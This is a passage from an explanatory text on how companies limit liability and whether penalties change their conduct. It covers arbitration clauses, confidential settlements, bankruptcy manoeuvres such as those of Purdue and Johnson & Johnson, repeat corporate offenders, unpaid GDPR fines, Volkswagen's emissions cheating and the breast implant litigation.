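When a law sets a fixed sum for each violation, plaintiffs don't have to prove how much they were harmed, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. White Castle, a hamburger chain, required its workers to scan a fingerprint to see their payslips and use its computers. An Illinois law passed in 2008 required their consent, but White Castle didn't ask for it until 2018. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three that every scan was a separate violation. Nobody had stolen or misused the fingerprints, but White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion to about 9,500 workers, or $1.8 million each.

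Critics say sums like these bear no relation to harm. Such sums can also push a company with a good defence into settling, because losing would ruin it. Courts have some ways to limit them. The majority in *Cothron* noted that trial judges could award less than the maximum, and asked the legislature to clarify its intentions. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit considered a $925 million award against a marketing company, based on $500 for each of 1.85 million automated calls. It held that a total can be unconstitutionally severe even when the amount for each violation is not.

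The opposite argument follows from Shavell's rule that damages should exceed the harm when a company will probably escape paying. Most people never learn who has copied their data, and asking for consent costs very little. But a count of fingerprint scans measures neither the harm nor the company's chance of escaping. A worker who scanned her finger four times a day was not hurt four times as badly as a colleague who scanned once, and her extra scans did not make White Castle more likely to escape paying.

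Illinois changed the law in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same person's biometric data by the same method now commits one violation, and the person can recover damages only once. Damages are still $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one, and the person still does not have to prove harm. Under this rule, White Castle's maximum would be $9.5 million if it had been negligent and $47.5 million if it had been reckless. It settled with its workers in 2024 for $9.4 million.

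Torrez wants New Mexico's legislators to rewrite the Unfair Practices Act in the next session. He says the $5,000 maximum penalty is too low because nobody has adjusted it for inflation in more than 50 years.

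## How do companies use contracts, secrecy and bankruptcy to limit claims?

White Castle's workers could sue together in open court, and the company was able to pay, but many people with claims lack at least one of these advantages. A contract clause may force them to bring their claims individually, a confidential settlement may hide evidence they need, and a bankruptcy may stop their lawsuits and limit the money left to pay them.

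### A $30 claim

Vincent and Liza Concepcion signed up for a mobile phone plan that came with free phones, and the company, now AT&T Mobility, charged them $30.22 in sales tax on the phones' full price. They sued in 2006, and their case became part of a class action. But their contract sent every dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury, usually with little discovery and almost no right of appeal. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the contract also required customers to bring claims in their "individual capacity" and not as members of a class.

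California's courts refused to enforce such class waivers when customers accused a company of deliberately cheating large numbers of them out of small sums. In *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 preempted California's rule. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that Congress wanted arbitration to be quick and informal, and that class procedures would make it slow and too risky for defendants. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, asked what rational lawyer would represent the Concepcions for a share of a $30.22 claim.

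AT&T's contract was unusually generous. The company paid the cost of arbitrating any non-frivolous claim, and promised at least $7,500 to a customer who won more than its last offer. Someone who complained would probably have done well, but few people complain about $30. If a company wrongly charged a million customers $30 each, and 600 of them brought claims and won, it would refund $18,000 and keep nearly $30 million.

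In 2015 a federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), reported that consumers filed roughly 600 arbitration cases a year in the financial markets it studied. Arbitration clauses covered as many as 80 million people in the credit card market alone. According to JD Supra's summary of the study, arbitrators awarded consumers less than $175,000 in damages over two years and ordered consumers to pay companies $2.8 million. Mondaq reports that the American Arbitration Association, a leading provider, then charged consumers $200 to file a claim under $10,000, more than six times what the Concepcions had lost. The CFPB also thought that some people never file claims because they do not know a company has harmed them.

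According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Report (2015), three industry groups replied that the study in fact showed arbitration to be "faster, less expensive and far more effective" than class actions. They have a fair point about the data, because most arbitrations end in a settlement and the terms were not available for the study. Class members often get little too. Facebook's users received about $30 each, but they only had to fill in a form, and Facebook had to pay $725 million. The CFPB banned class waivers in many financial contracts in 2017, but Congress repealed the ban before companies had to comply.

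An arbitration clause binds only people who have agreed to it, so it would not have bound Elaine Herzberg, who had no contract with Uber. Nor does it stop an attorney general from suing over a company's treatment of customers who did agree. Companies sometimes try to apply a clause to claims that have little to do with the original contract. In 2024 Disney argued that a widower could not take it to court over his wife's fatal allergic reaction at a restaurant in its Florida resort, because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument after a public outcry. Some chatbot developers also put arbitration clauses in their terms.

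### Filing thousands of claims at once

To persuade courts that arbitration was fair, companies had agreed to pay most of the fees, which arbitration providers charged for each case. Plaintiffs' lawyers saw that they could use these fees to put pressure on the companies, and from about 2018 they began recruiting thousands of customers or workers and filing their claims together. Goodwin's *Mass Arbitration* (2025), republished by Mondaq, puts the administrative fees for 10,000 claims at more than $15 million under the American Arbitration Association's old prices.

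In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 of its couriers, at a cost of about $9.5 million in fees. DoorDash had wanted to settle with them as a class instead, and the judge called this hypocrisy. Amazon faced about 75,000 claims over recordings made by its Alexa speakers. In 2021 it dropped its arbitration clause and let customers go to court.

Mass arbitration now brings in far more claims than the CFPB counted. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) received 247,327 consumer claims through mass filings in 2024, according to its *Mass Arbitration in 2024*, and 104,556 in 2025. Of the 6,360 consumer cases that closed in 2025 after reaching the stage of individual hearings, 72% settled and arbitrators decided fewer than 1%, according to the AAA's *Mass Arbitration in Transition*.

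Skadden, a law firm that defends companies, argues in *The AAA’s Infographic and the Continued Abuse of Mass Arbitration* (2025) that companies usually settle these claims to avoid the fees, regardless of merit. The AAA accepts that this is one possible explanation. But class waivers also protected companies regardless of merit, because they made even a strong $30 claim too expensive to bring.

The providers and the courts have since reduced the pressure on companies. The AAA and its main rival changed their rules and fees in 2024 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The AAA now charges a flat initial fee, and one arbitrator settles preliminary disputes for the whole group before the individual cases begin. Also in 2024, the Seventh Circuit ruled that Samsung did not have to pay the fees for tens of thousands of claims, partly because the claimants had not proved that they had agreed to arbitrate.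 But the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Ticketmaster's terms, which sent claims to a new provider that could apply the results of a few test cases to customers who had taken no part in them.

### What the next victim does not learn

Companies can keep much of what a lawsuit reveals secret, even though lawsuits are public. A judge can issue a protective order that forbids the lawyers who receive documents in discovery from showing them to anyone else. If the case settles, the company can make silence a condition of payment. The next victim's lawyer then has to gather the evidence again.

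Brooke Melton died in Georgia in March 2010 when the ignition switch in her Chevrolet Cobalt failed and she lost control, Insurance Journal (2015) reported. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. An engineer working for Lance Cooper, her parents' lawyer, found that General Motors (GM) had changed the switch in later cars without changing its part number. In July 2013 GM's outside lawyers warned the company that a jury might award punitive damages because it had done almost nothing about the fault for nine years. Two months later GM settled confidentially with her parents for $5 million.

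GM began to recall the cars in February 2014, more than a decade after it first knew of the problem, according to IndustryWeek. Cooper then sent evidence from the Melton case to the federal safety regulator and argued that the recall left out other dangerous models. The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars. The Meltons asked to cancel their settlement, accused GM of withholding evidence, and settled again in 2015, also confidentially. Reuters (2017) put the toll at 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and GM's penalties and settlements at about $2.5 billion.

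It is hard to say how many of those people would have lived if the early cases had been public. Only five months passed between the Melton settlement and the recall, but GM had settled other Cobalt cases before hers. Plaintiffs later alleged that these confidential settlements were part of a scheme to conceal the defect. They asked to see GM's communications with its lawyers, as Minnesota had done with the tobacco companies, but a judge ruled that they were privileged (Cole (2015), in *Judge: Communication Between GM, Lawyers About Ignition Switches Can Stay Secret*).

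The defect in Firestone's tyres stayed hidden from the public for years. The treads could peel off at high speed, often on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. Families began to sue in the early 1990s, and Firestone settled their cases under protective orders and confidentiality terms. The public learned of the pattern only in February 2000, from a Houston television station. Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres that August, and the regulator later linked the tyres to 271 deaths.

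Some plaintiffs' lawyers and a safety consultant also kept quiet about Firestone's tyres. They had noticed the pattern of failures by 1996 but did not tell the regulator, because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would weaken their cases. Most of the known deaths came later. In 2000 Congress required vehicle and tyre makers to report claims of death and injury to the regulator. GM was subject to that rule during most of the years when it was settling Cobalt cases, so reporting claims was not enough on its own to expose the danger.

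Some states limit this kind of secrecy. A 1990 Florida law bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a "public hazard" and makes contracts that conceal one unenforceable. Texas adopted a rule the same year that presumes court records are open, including unfiled settlements and discovery documents that bear on public health or safety. Washington State followed in 1993. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed similar limits for federal courts, without success. The state laws work poorly when both sides want secrecy, because somebody has to tell the judge about the hazard.

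Arthur Miller, then a Harvard law professor, made the best-known case for confidentiality in 1991. He argued that companies hand over documents more readily when a protective order keeps them from competitors, and that without one the two sides would fight over each document. Plaintiffs may also want to keep their medical records private. A company will often pay more for silence, and a family with large medical bills may badly need that money. But the company pays extra because it expects to save more on claims that other people never bring.

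In 2002 the federal trial judges in South Carolina stopped sealing settlements filed with their court, and their chief judge later reported that cases kept settling. This is weak evidence that companies would still settle without secrecy, because the parties could sign a confidential agreement and not file it, as most do. A study by the research arm of the federal courts found sealed settlements in only 0.44% of nearly 289,000 civil cases.

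### Bankruptcy and the asbestos trusts

GM also tried to use its bankruptcy to block claims by owners of the faulty cars. In 2009 a new company had bought most of the old GM's business, and it argued that the sale freed it from many claims over earlier defects. An appeals court rejected the argument in 2016, according to The Detroit Bureau. GM had known about the switch but had not told the owners, so they had no chance to protect their claims in the bankruptcy.

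When a company files under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, it keeps operating while it negotiates with its creditors, and lawsuits against it stop. If the court approves a plan, the creditors get what the plan gives them and can no longer sue the company for the rest. Congress designed the procedure mainly for companies that could not pay their lenders and suppliers. In August 1982 Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, used it to deal with injured people's claims. The company was profitable and paying its bills, but it faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected tens of thousands more, because asbestos diseases often appear decades after exposure.

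The plan created a trust, which began work in 1988 with cash, bonds, insurance money and a large block of the company's shares. People with asbestos claims had to apply to the trust instead of suing the company, even if they fell ill years later. The trust paid claims in full at first, but it almost ran out of money within two years and has since paid only a percentage of each claim's value. *What Is an Asbestos Bankruptcy Trust Fund?*, a law firm's guide, explains that trustees set such percentages by comparing a fund's assets with the claims they expect.

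The Johns-Manville trust paid 5.1% of a claim's standard value in 2025, according to Drugwatch, a legal marketing site. The standard value for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, is $350,000, so a patient would receive about $17,850. By 2026, according to the law firm Motley Rice, the trust had paid more than $5 billion to over a million people, or roughly $5,000 each. The Celotex Asbestos Trust pays 7%, and the highest rate among the large trusts is about 60%. Many patients worked with asbestos from several companies and can claim from more than one trust.

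The trust paid only 5%, but without it the first people to sue could have taken everything, leaving nothing for people who fell ill in the 2000s. The victims also gained from the company's recovery, because the trust was the main shareholder and received most of the about $2 billion that Berkshire Hathaway paid for the company in 2001. In 1994 Congress wrote the Johns-Manville model into bankruptcy law, but only for asbestos.

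### The Sacklers and Purdue Pharma

The Sackler family, who owned Purdue Pharma, wanted bankruptcy's protection from lawsuits without going bankrupt themselves. Purdue made OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and filed for bankruptcy in September 2019 facing thousands of lawsuits over addiction and overdoses. From 2008 to 2018 it had paid about $10.7 billion to members of the family, who said nearly half went on taxes for the business (Mulvihill (2026), in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*). Under an earlier plan, the family would have contributed up to $6 billion. In return, the court would have barred opioid lawsuits against them, even by people who had never agreed to the deal.

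In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that plan by five votes to four. It held that bankruptcy law does not let a court cancel claims against someone who is not bankrupt unless the people who hold those claims consent (SCOTUSblog, *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P*). A bankrupt person must normally give up most of what they own, and even then some debts survive, such as debts from fraud. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Supreme Court Reverses Purdue* notes that the Sacklers wanted a broader release while keeping part of their fortune. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, called the decision "devastating" for more than 100,000 victims and their families, who stood to lose money they had spent years negotiating for (American Health Law Association).

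The victims had to wait longer for the money but did not lose it. Under the plan that replaced the old one, the Sacklers pay $6.5 billion to $7 billion. Creditors who choose not to release the family from liability can still sue but receive a smaller payment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. More than 99% of the creditors who voted supported the plan, which took effect on 1 May 2026. *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, by the company's lawyers at Davis Polk, credits bankruptcy with stopping a "tsunami of litigation" that would have destroyed the value available to victims, and with holding the deal together after the ruling.

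Most of the money goes to governments to fight the opioid crisis. Individual victims share up to $865 million and can expect about $8,000 to $16,000 each, if they can prove that a doctor prescribed them the drug. Lawyers and other professionals had already received more than $1 billion.

The Sackler family has 15 years to pay. At Purdue's criminal sentencing, the company's lawyers told Judge Madeline Cox Arleo that the Sacklers needed time to sell other businesses. She answered that they would "rather pay it from future money than pay it now". They paid $1.5 billion on the first day. If they paid the other $5.5 billion in equal yearly instalments and earned 10% on their investments, the whole settlement would cost them about $4.3 billion in today's money. The true figure is higher because the largest payments come early.

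Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes, but prosecutors charged no individual. Arleo, who had sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, said she was aware that "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence". Purdue no longer exists, and a new company, Knoa Pharma, has taken over its business, with a board the states appointed and no duty to maximise profits. Purdue must also make 30 million internal documents public, according to WTOP (2026), so this bankruptcy produced far more disclosure than most settlements do.

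### The Texas two-step

Johnson & Johnson had plenty of money when tens of thousands of people claimed that its talc baby powder had given them cancer. In October 2021, it used a manoeuvre that lawyers call the Texas two-step. Texas law lets a company split in two and decide which half gets the assets and which gets the liabilities. The half with the lawsuits then files for bankruptcy, while the other half carries on in business. Over the next three years, Johnson & Johnson tried to settle the claims through three bankruptcies.

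| Filing | Money offered | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $2 billion to begin with | The subsidiary was not in financial distress |
| April 2023 | $8.9 billion | The same reason |
| September 2024 | About $9 billion | Faulty votes, and releases for other companies without claimants' consent |

The first bankruptcy attempt failed because Johnson & Johnson had agreed to fund the subsidiary for up to about $61.5 billion if necessary. It had made this promise to show that the claimants would lose nothing. The Third Circuit reasoned that a company with that much support did not need bankruptcy. The subsidiary filed again a few hours after the first case ended, this time with less support, but the court still found no financial distress.

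Some of the claimants' lawyers wanted the second plan to succeed. In *Victims, Johnson & Johnson Reach Multibillion-Dollar Resolution of Talc-Cancer Lawsuits* (2023), Nachawati Law Group welcomed the $8.9 billion and said it expected the amount to grow to about $12 billion over time. For the third attempt, Johnson & Johnson collected votes before filing and said 83% of claimants approved. RTTNews reported that the judge estimated at least half of those votes were invalid. He rejected the plan in March 2025.

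Johnson & Johnson's best argument for bankruptcy was that people with similar claims get very different results at trial. In 2018 a Missouri jury awarded 22 women $4.69 billion, which an appeals court cut to about $2.1 billion. But Johnson & Johnson (2025) said it had won 16 of the 17 ovarian cancer cases tried in the previous 11 years. Courts could never have tried all the remaining cases, and a bankruptcy plan could have paid everyone with the same illness on the same scale. However, the bankruptcies kept the lawsuits on hold for more than three years, while many of the claimants were seriously ill.

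Johnson & Johnson went back to court, and in July 2026 it agreed to pay an estimated $5.5 billion to settle about 76,000 ovarian cancer claims, or roughly $72,000 each, provided that claimants holding 95% of the claims accept. Chris Seeger, who helped negotiate for the claimants, said the total could reach $7 billion or more, according to Insurance Journal's *Johnson & Johnson Announces $5.5 Billion Settlement of Talc Lawsuits* (2026). He also said that current claimants could get more than the bankruptcy plan offered, and within 18 months instead of over a decade or longer, because the deal leaves out future claims. People who fall ill later can still sue, but they have no fund to draw on, as asbestos victims do.

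The price also reflects weak evidence on causation. Days before the settlement, the plaintiffs withdrew the experts who were to testify that talc had caused the cancer in two test cases. The court then ordered the remaining plaintiffs to show why it should not dismiss their claims too (Johnson & Johnson (2026)). A 2020 analysis of about 250,000 American women found no statistically significant link between powder use and ovarian cancer, but in 2024 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified talc as probably carcinogenic. The claims that asbestos in the powder caused mesothelioma have a firmer scientific basis, and a few still go to trial. In November 2026 a Massachusetts jury awarded $1.9 million in one of them (Law360's *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer*).

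Other companies have had more success with the two-step, because the Fourth Circuit, which covers North Carolina, makes it much harder to have a bankruptcy dismissed at the start. Georgia-Pacific, a profitable maker of paper and building products, moved its asbestos claims into a subsidiary called Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina in November 2017. Eight years later, Bestwall was still in bankruptcy and the lawsuits were on hold.

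## Do fines and settlements change how companies behave?

Even when a company does pay, critics often say that it treats the penalty as a cost of doing business. That worry is reasonable if the company still gains from breaking the law after paying the fine. *Profiting from Pollution* (Atkinson, 2023) tested this on all civil violations of the US Clean Air Act by fixed sources such as factories and power plants. On conservative assumptions, most violations were not profitable after the fine, but 36% were, including almost all the large ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants its penalties to take away whatever a polluter saved, but they would have had to be four times as high to do so.

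### Companies that offend again

American prosecutors seldom put a large company on trial. They usually offer it one of the two deals that Boeing got, either a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charge, or a non-prosecution agreement, in which they normally file no charge and no judge is involved. These deals became common after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was convicted in 2002 and collapsed. In *Structural Reform Prosecution*, Garrett (2007) gave that name to the new approach of trying to reform a company instead of convicting it.

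Garrett also helped create the Corporate Prosecution Registry, a public database of federal cases against companies. Lund and Sarin (2021) used his data in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* to study repeat offending. They started with 384 prosecutions of publicly traded companies between 2001 and 2018. After merging those that arose from the same misconduct, they had 272 companies, of which prosecutors had pursued 51 (18.7%) more than once. HSBC, for example, paid $1.9 billion in 2012 after admitting that it had helped drug cartels launder money. It signed another agreement in 2018 over fraud in currency trading, and a third in 2019 for helping Americans evade tax.

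In her 2021 *Speech by Deputy Attorney General Monaco on Corporate Criminal Enforcement*, Lisa Monaco reported that 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's recent significant cases involved a company that had settled with the department before. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* identified 38 companies that faced new federal criminal action after a settlement agreement, and 24 of them received another agreement.

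These figures do not prove that the agreements fail, because the repeat offenders were much larger than the rest, and a bank with 200,000 employees has far more opportunities to offend than a firm with 200. But their size also made their penalties lighter relative to their assets. Repeat offenders paid an average of $256 million, or 0.22% of assets, while one-time offenders paid $122 million, or 16.84%. A few tiny companies with ruinous fines could have raised the 16.84% average a lot, so the typical gap is probably narrower.

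*Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) compares companies that got agreements with companies that pleaded guilty, in cases settled between 2003 and 2018. The companies with agreements were later less likely to face another prosecution or an accounting case from the Securities and Exchange Commission, but more likely to break other federal, state and local regulations. Prosecutors choose which companies get agreements, so some of these differences may have existed beforehand.

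De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019) found no sign that agreements to avoid a conviction protect innocent employees, which is the usual reason for making them. Three years after an agreement, the changes in companies' staff numbers and sales were each about 11 percentage points worse than at prosecuted companies. An agreement does keep a conviction off the company's record, as Byars (2025) notes in *Recidivist Organizational Offenders and the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*.

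In 2021 Monaco told prosecutors to consider a company's whole history of misconduct, related or not. The Institute for Legal Reform (2022), an arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objected that the instruction had no clear limit. Prosecutors also kept making exceptions. For example, ABB, a Swiss engineering company with a significant record of misconduct, got another deferred prosecution agreement. Monaco justified the agreement by pointing out that ABB had come forward promptly.

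The US Justice Department has become more lenient. In May 2025 it promised not to charge companies that report themselves, cooperate fully and repair the damage. A year later, federal prosecutors in Manhattan offered similar terms even when senior managers had taken part or the press had already exposed the fraud. Prosecutors argue that companies will not come forward without a reward, and most corporate fraud probably stays hidden. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how the policy could backfire. Leniency makes misconduct more profitable, so a company may do more of it before confessing, and the total harm can rise even if the misconduct ends sooner. The model does not show how often this happens.

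### What investors make of a penalty

A fine may be only a small part of what a company loses. British financial regulators announce a case only when it is over, and publish the full penalty at the same time. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) used this to separate the penalty from the rest of the fall in a company's market value, which it attributed to damaged reputation. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine.

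The share price fell only when the company had harmed its own customers or investors. When it had harmed other people, the price did not fall, and in an earlier version of the study Armour and colleagues (2011) found that it rose slightly, if it moved at all. Customers have little reason to leave a company that hurts somebody else. The three researchers concluded on VoxEU, a website for economic research, that fines should be much larger in such cases. DuPont's neighbours and Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by Uber's test car, were outsiders of this kind.

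Investors usually learn of a case long before it ends. Lund and Sarin note that a company's shares typically fall when prosecutors file charges, recover quickly, and rise when the fine is announced. Meta's shares rose after its 2026 settlement with the states. Such a rise means investors had feared something worse, so it doesn't show that the penalty cost the company nothing.

### Fines that nobody has paid

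The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law since 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The regulator in the country where a company has its European base leads enforcement, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by April 2026 and collected about €20 million, or half of one per cent, according to its public list, *Fines*. A 2022 fine on Meta accounted for €17 million of the money collected. Most of the other payments came from Irish organisations, including banks, councils and a courier firm. By September the total imposed had reached about €4.5 billion, but companies had still paid barely €20 million, The Irish Times reported in *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

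Under Irish law, a company does not have to pay a fine until a court confirms it, and the regulator cannot collect during an appeal, which can take many years. The commission fined WhatsApp, which Meta owns, €225 million in August 2021, after a board of European regulators told it to increase the amount. WhatsApp challenged the board's decision, but a lower EU court refused to hear the case. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) ruled that the lower court had to hear it, so the EU courts have yet to consider whether WhatsApp broke the law. LinkedIn's challenge to a €310 million fine from 2024 had reached the Irish Supreme Court by October, but only on preliminary issues (The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026)). If a company earns 10% a year on its money and owes no interest, a five-year delay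 reduces the real cost of a fine by 38%.

The three largest fines on different companies had very different results.

| Company and fine | What it did | What happened to the fine | What happened to the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, €1.2 billion, 2023 | Sent Europeans' data to the United States | Under appeal in April 2026 | Continued, because the EU approved a new legal basis for transfers before Meta had to stop |
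| Amazon, €746 million, 2021 | Used personal data to target advertisements without a valid legal basis | Annulled in March 2026 | Amazon changed it |
| TikTok, €530 million, 2025 | Sent Europeans' data to China | Upheld by the High Court in June 2026 | The regulator has to reconsider its ban |

Amazon was fined by the CNPD, the regulator in Luxembourg, where the company has its European base. A court there agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but annulled the fine because the CNPD had not considered whether Amazon was at least negligent. The EU's top court had introduced that requirement only after the CNPD's decision. According to the CNPD (2026), Amazon had obeyed the order to change its practices before the court annulled the fine.

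Ireland's regulator won a large fine against TikTok but has not yet stopped its data transfers to China, whereas Luxembourg's regulator changed a company's conduct without collecting any money. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the High Court upheld the finding against TikTok and the fine, but not the order to suspend transfers. The court had overturned that order on procedural grounds, according to *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (The News International, 2026).

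### Volkswagen's test detector

Few companies have paid as heavily for misconduct as Volkswagen. In September 2015 it admitted that it had rigged millions of diesel cars to cheat pollution tests. The engine software detected laboratory tests from signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the car followed a standard pattern of speeds. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the excess by measuring emissions while driving the cars.

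Dieselgate has cost Volkswagen more than $37.4 billion in fines, penalties and legal fees, according to Burnett's *Former VW execs go to jail after Dieselgate scandal*. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, and judges there sent an engineer, James Liang, to prison for 40 months and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, for seven years.

German courts took longer, and it was May 2025 before a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers after a four-year trial. It sentenced Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, to four and a half years in prison and Hanno Jelden, another senior engineer, to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. Claims Journal (2025) put the damage to drivers at €2.1 billion. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until 2015, denied wrongdoing. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, but Germany does not extradite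 its citizens to the United States, and his German trial stopped in 2024 because of his health.

Since 2017 the EU has also required new car models to pass an emissions test on the road, where this kind of software is much less useful. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to check cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each car that doesn't comply. Diesel's share of new cars in the EU fell from about half in 2015 to about 12% in 2024, though city bans and electric cars also contributed. Volkswagen remained one of the world's two largest carmakers.

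### Why executives are rarely punished

Several Volkswagen managers went to prison, which was unusual. Garrett found that prosecutors charged individuals in only 34% of the corporate agreements signed between 2001 and 2014. Most of those people were junior employees, and fewer than a third of them went to prison.

One reason is that a prosecutor normally has to prove what a particular person knew and intended, while many people contribute to decisions in a large company. Between 2011 and 2015, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened as many as 2 million accounts that customers had not authorised. The bank dismissed 5,300 people. Complaints had reached the office of the chief executive, John Stumpf, but prosecutors never charged him. A banking regulator, which did not need to prove a crime, later fined him $17.5 million and banned him from the industry.

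Another reason is that companies can protect their managers from the cost. They often promise to cover executives' legal bills and buy insurance that pays many claims against directors. In 2021 Volkswagen agreed to settle its own claims against Winterkorn and other former executives for about €288 million. Insurers were to pay €270 million of that and Winterkorn €11.2 million. Germany's highest civil court later found fault with the shareholders' vote on the deal. Admati and colleagues add that a company can give a manager more shares, so the expected gain from misconduct offsets the risk of a personal fine.

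American law has two main exceptions to the need to prove personal involvement. One is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which a court can convict an executive who had the power to prevent certain offences and failed to, even if the executive didn't know about them. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1975 in the case of John Park, who was fined $250 after rats were found in a warehouse of the supermarket chain he ran. The doctrine applies mainly to food, medicines and the environment, and the penalties are usually small.

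The second exception is the duty of oversight that a Delaware court set out in *Caremark* in 1996. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, and must not ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win these cases, because they have to show bad faith and not just poor judgement. Boeing's shareholders did better. The company's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes, and the directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

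Lund and Sarin argue for more personal liability for executives. A fine on the company falls on its shareholders, who may not have owned the shares when the crime happened and can do little to prevent the next one. Executives set the company's targets and can change them, and insurance can't protect them from prison. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed making executives of very large companies criminally liable if they negligently allow their companies to break the law in ways that harm many people.

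The main objection to imprisoning executives for a subordinate's crime is that criminal law normally punishes people for what they knew or intended, not for carelessness. Executives who faced this risk might also avoid worthwhile risks, or avoid learning about problems. And if prosecutors simply bring more cases under existing law, they will probably charge more junior employees, whose part in a crime is easiest to prove. Lund and Sarin suggest a narrower offence for senior executives who know that a crime is taking place and help it along, by acting or by failing to act. That would answer much of the main objection, but it would not reach executives who take care not to know. Banning executives from an industry or recovering their past bonuses could reach some of them, and would require less proof than a prison sentence.

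### Changes that last

*Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) studied 193 agreements, a third of which required the company to accept a monitor, an outsider who checks its compliance from within. Companies with monitors committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than companies with agreements but no monitor. When the monitors left, violations returned to their old level. EPA inspections did not drop while a monitor was present, which suggests that laxer enforcement doesn't explain the difference. Monitors cost about 2% of net income, and the companies became less innovative, judging by their patents.

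Physical changes are harder to undo. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (Foroughi, Hamisheh Bahar and Ng, 2024) found that American power plants flagged by the EPA responded by generating less electricity, burning less coal and installing scrubbers, which remove pollutants from the smoke. A scrubber stays in place after the inspector leaves, and the regulator can measure the plant's emissions. Boeing's rewritten software also stays in place, and regulators could test it before they let the 737 MAX fly again.

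Court supervision has a weaker record. The cigarette makers spent eleven years contesting the corrective statements Judge Kessler had ordered. Once the shop signs were due, anyone could check that they were there, but orders about a company's internal procedures are harder to check. The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 order required Facebook to hire an outside auditor to assess its privacy programme every two years. In 2017 the auditor, PwC, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Its review covered February 2015 to February 2017, the period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had its users' data.

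## When has liability gone too far, and what did lawmakers do about it?

Most of the companies described so far paid too little, or too late, for harm they had caused. By contrast, the makers of silicone breast implants and of a drug for morning sickness paid billions of dollars, or gave up a product, over diseases that their products probably did not cause.

### Silicone breast implants

American surgeons began using silicone breast implants in 1962, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had power over medical devices. In 1984 a San Francisco jury found that Dow Corning's implants had given Maria Stern an autoimmune disease. Her lawyer, Dan Bolton, had found internal documents in a company storage area, but a court order sealed them. He used them again in December 1991 to win $7.3 million for another woman, and gave several to the FDA. According to Frontline's *Chronology of Silicone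 Breast Implants*, in January 1992 the agency asked manufacturers to suspend sales. In April it limited the implants to women having breast reconstruction.

The FDA acted because the manufacturers had not shown that the implants were safe, not because it had found that they caused disease. Many women understandably took the decision as a sign of danger. Lawsuits against Dow Corning rose from 137 at the end of 1991 to 19,092 three years later. A Houston jury awarded $25 million against another maker to a woman whose symptoms, lawyers and expert witnesses admitted, amounted to "a bad flu". In 1994 the manufacturers agreed to a $4.25 billion class settlement for women with certain illnesses, which did not require proof that the implants had caused them. About 440,000 women registered, far more than the money could cover, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in May 1995.

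By then the evidence was turning against the plaintiffs. More than a million American women had implants, so thousands of them would have developed autoimmune diseases anyway. To show that implants were to blame, researchers had to find more disease among women with implants than among similar women without them. A Mayo Clinic study in 1994 and a Harvard study of nurses in 1995 found no such difference. The Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999) reviewed 17 studies of connective tissue diseases such as lupus and found no consistent pattern of increased risk. In a critique of that review, Zuckerman and Lieberman (2005) objected that most of the research had looked for classic diseases rather than the unusual symptoms many women reported.

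Dow Corning agreed in July 1998 to pay $3.2 billion. Three other breast implant manufacturers agreed to pay almost $4 billion, according to California Healthline's *BREAST IMPLANTS*. Some of this money was for real injuries. Dow Corning's plan offered $20,000 for a ruptured implant, and the Institute of Medicine found that ruptures, infections and painful scarring were common. It also found that manufacturers had repeatedly changed their designs with little or no testing. The companies had been careless, but the disease claims depended on whether silicone made women ill.

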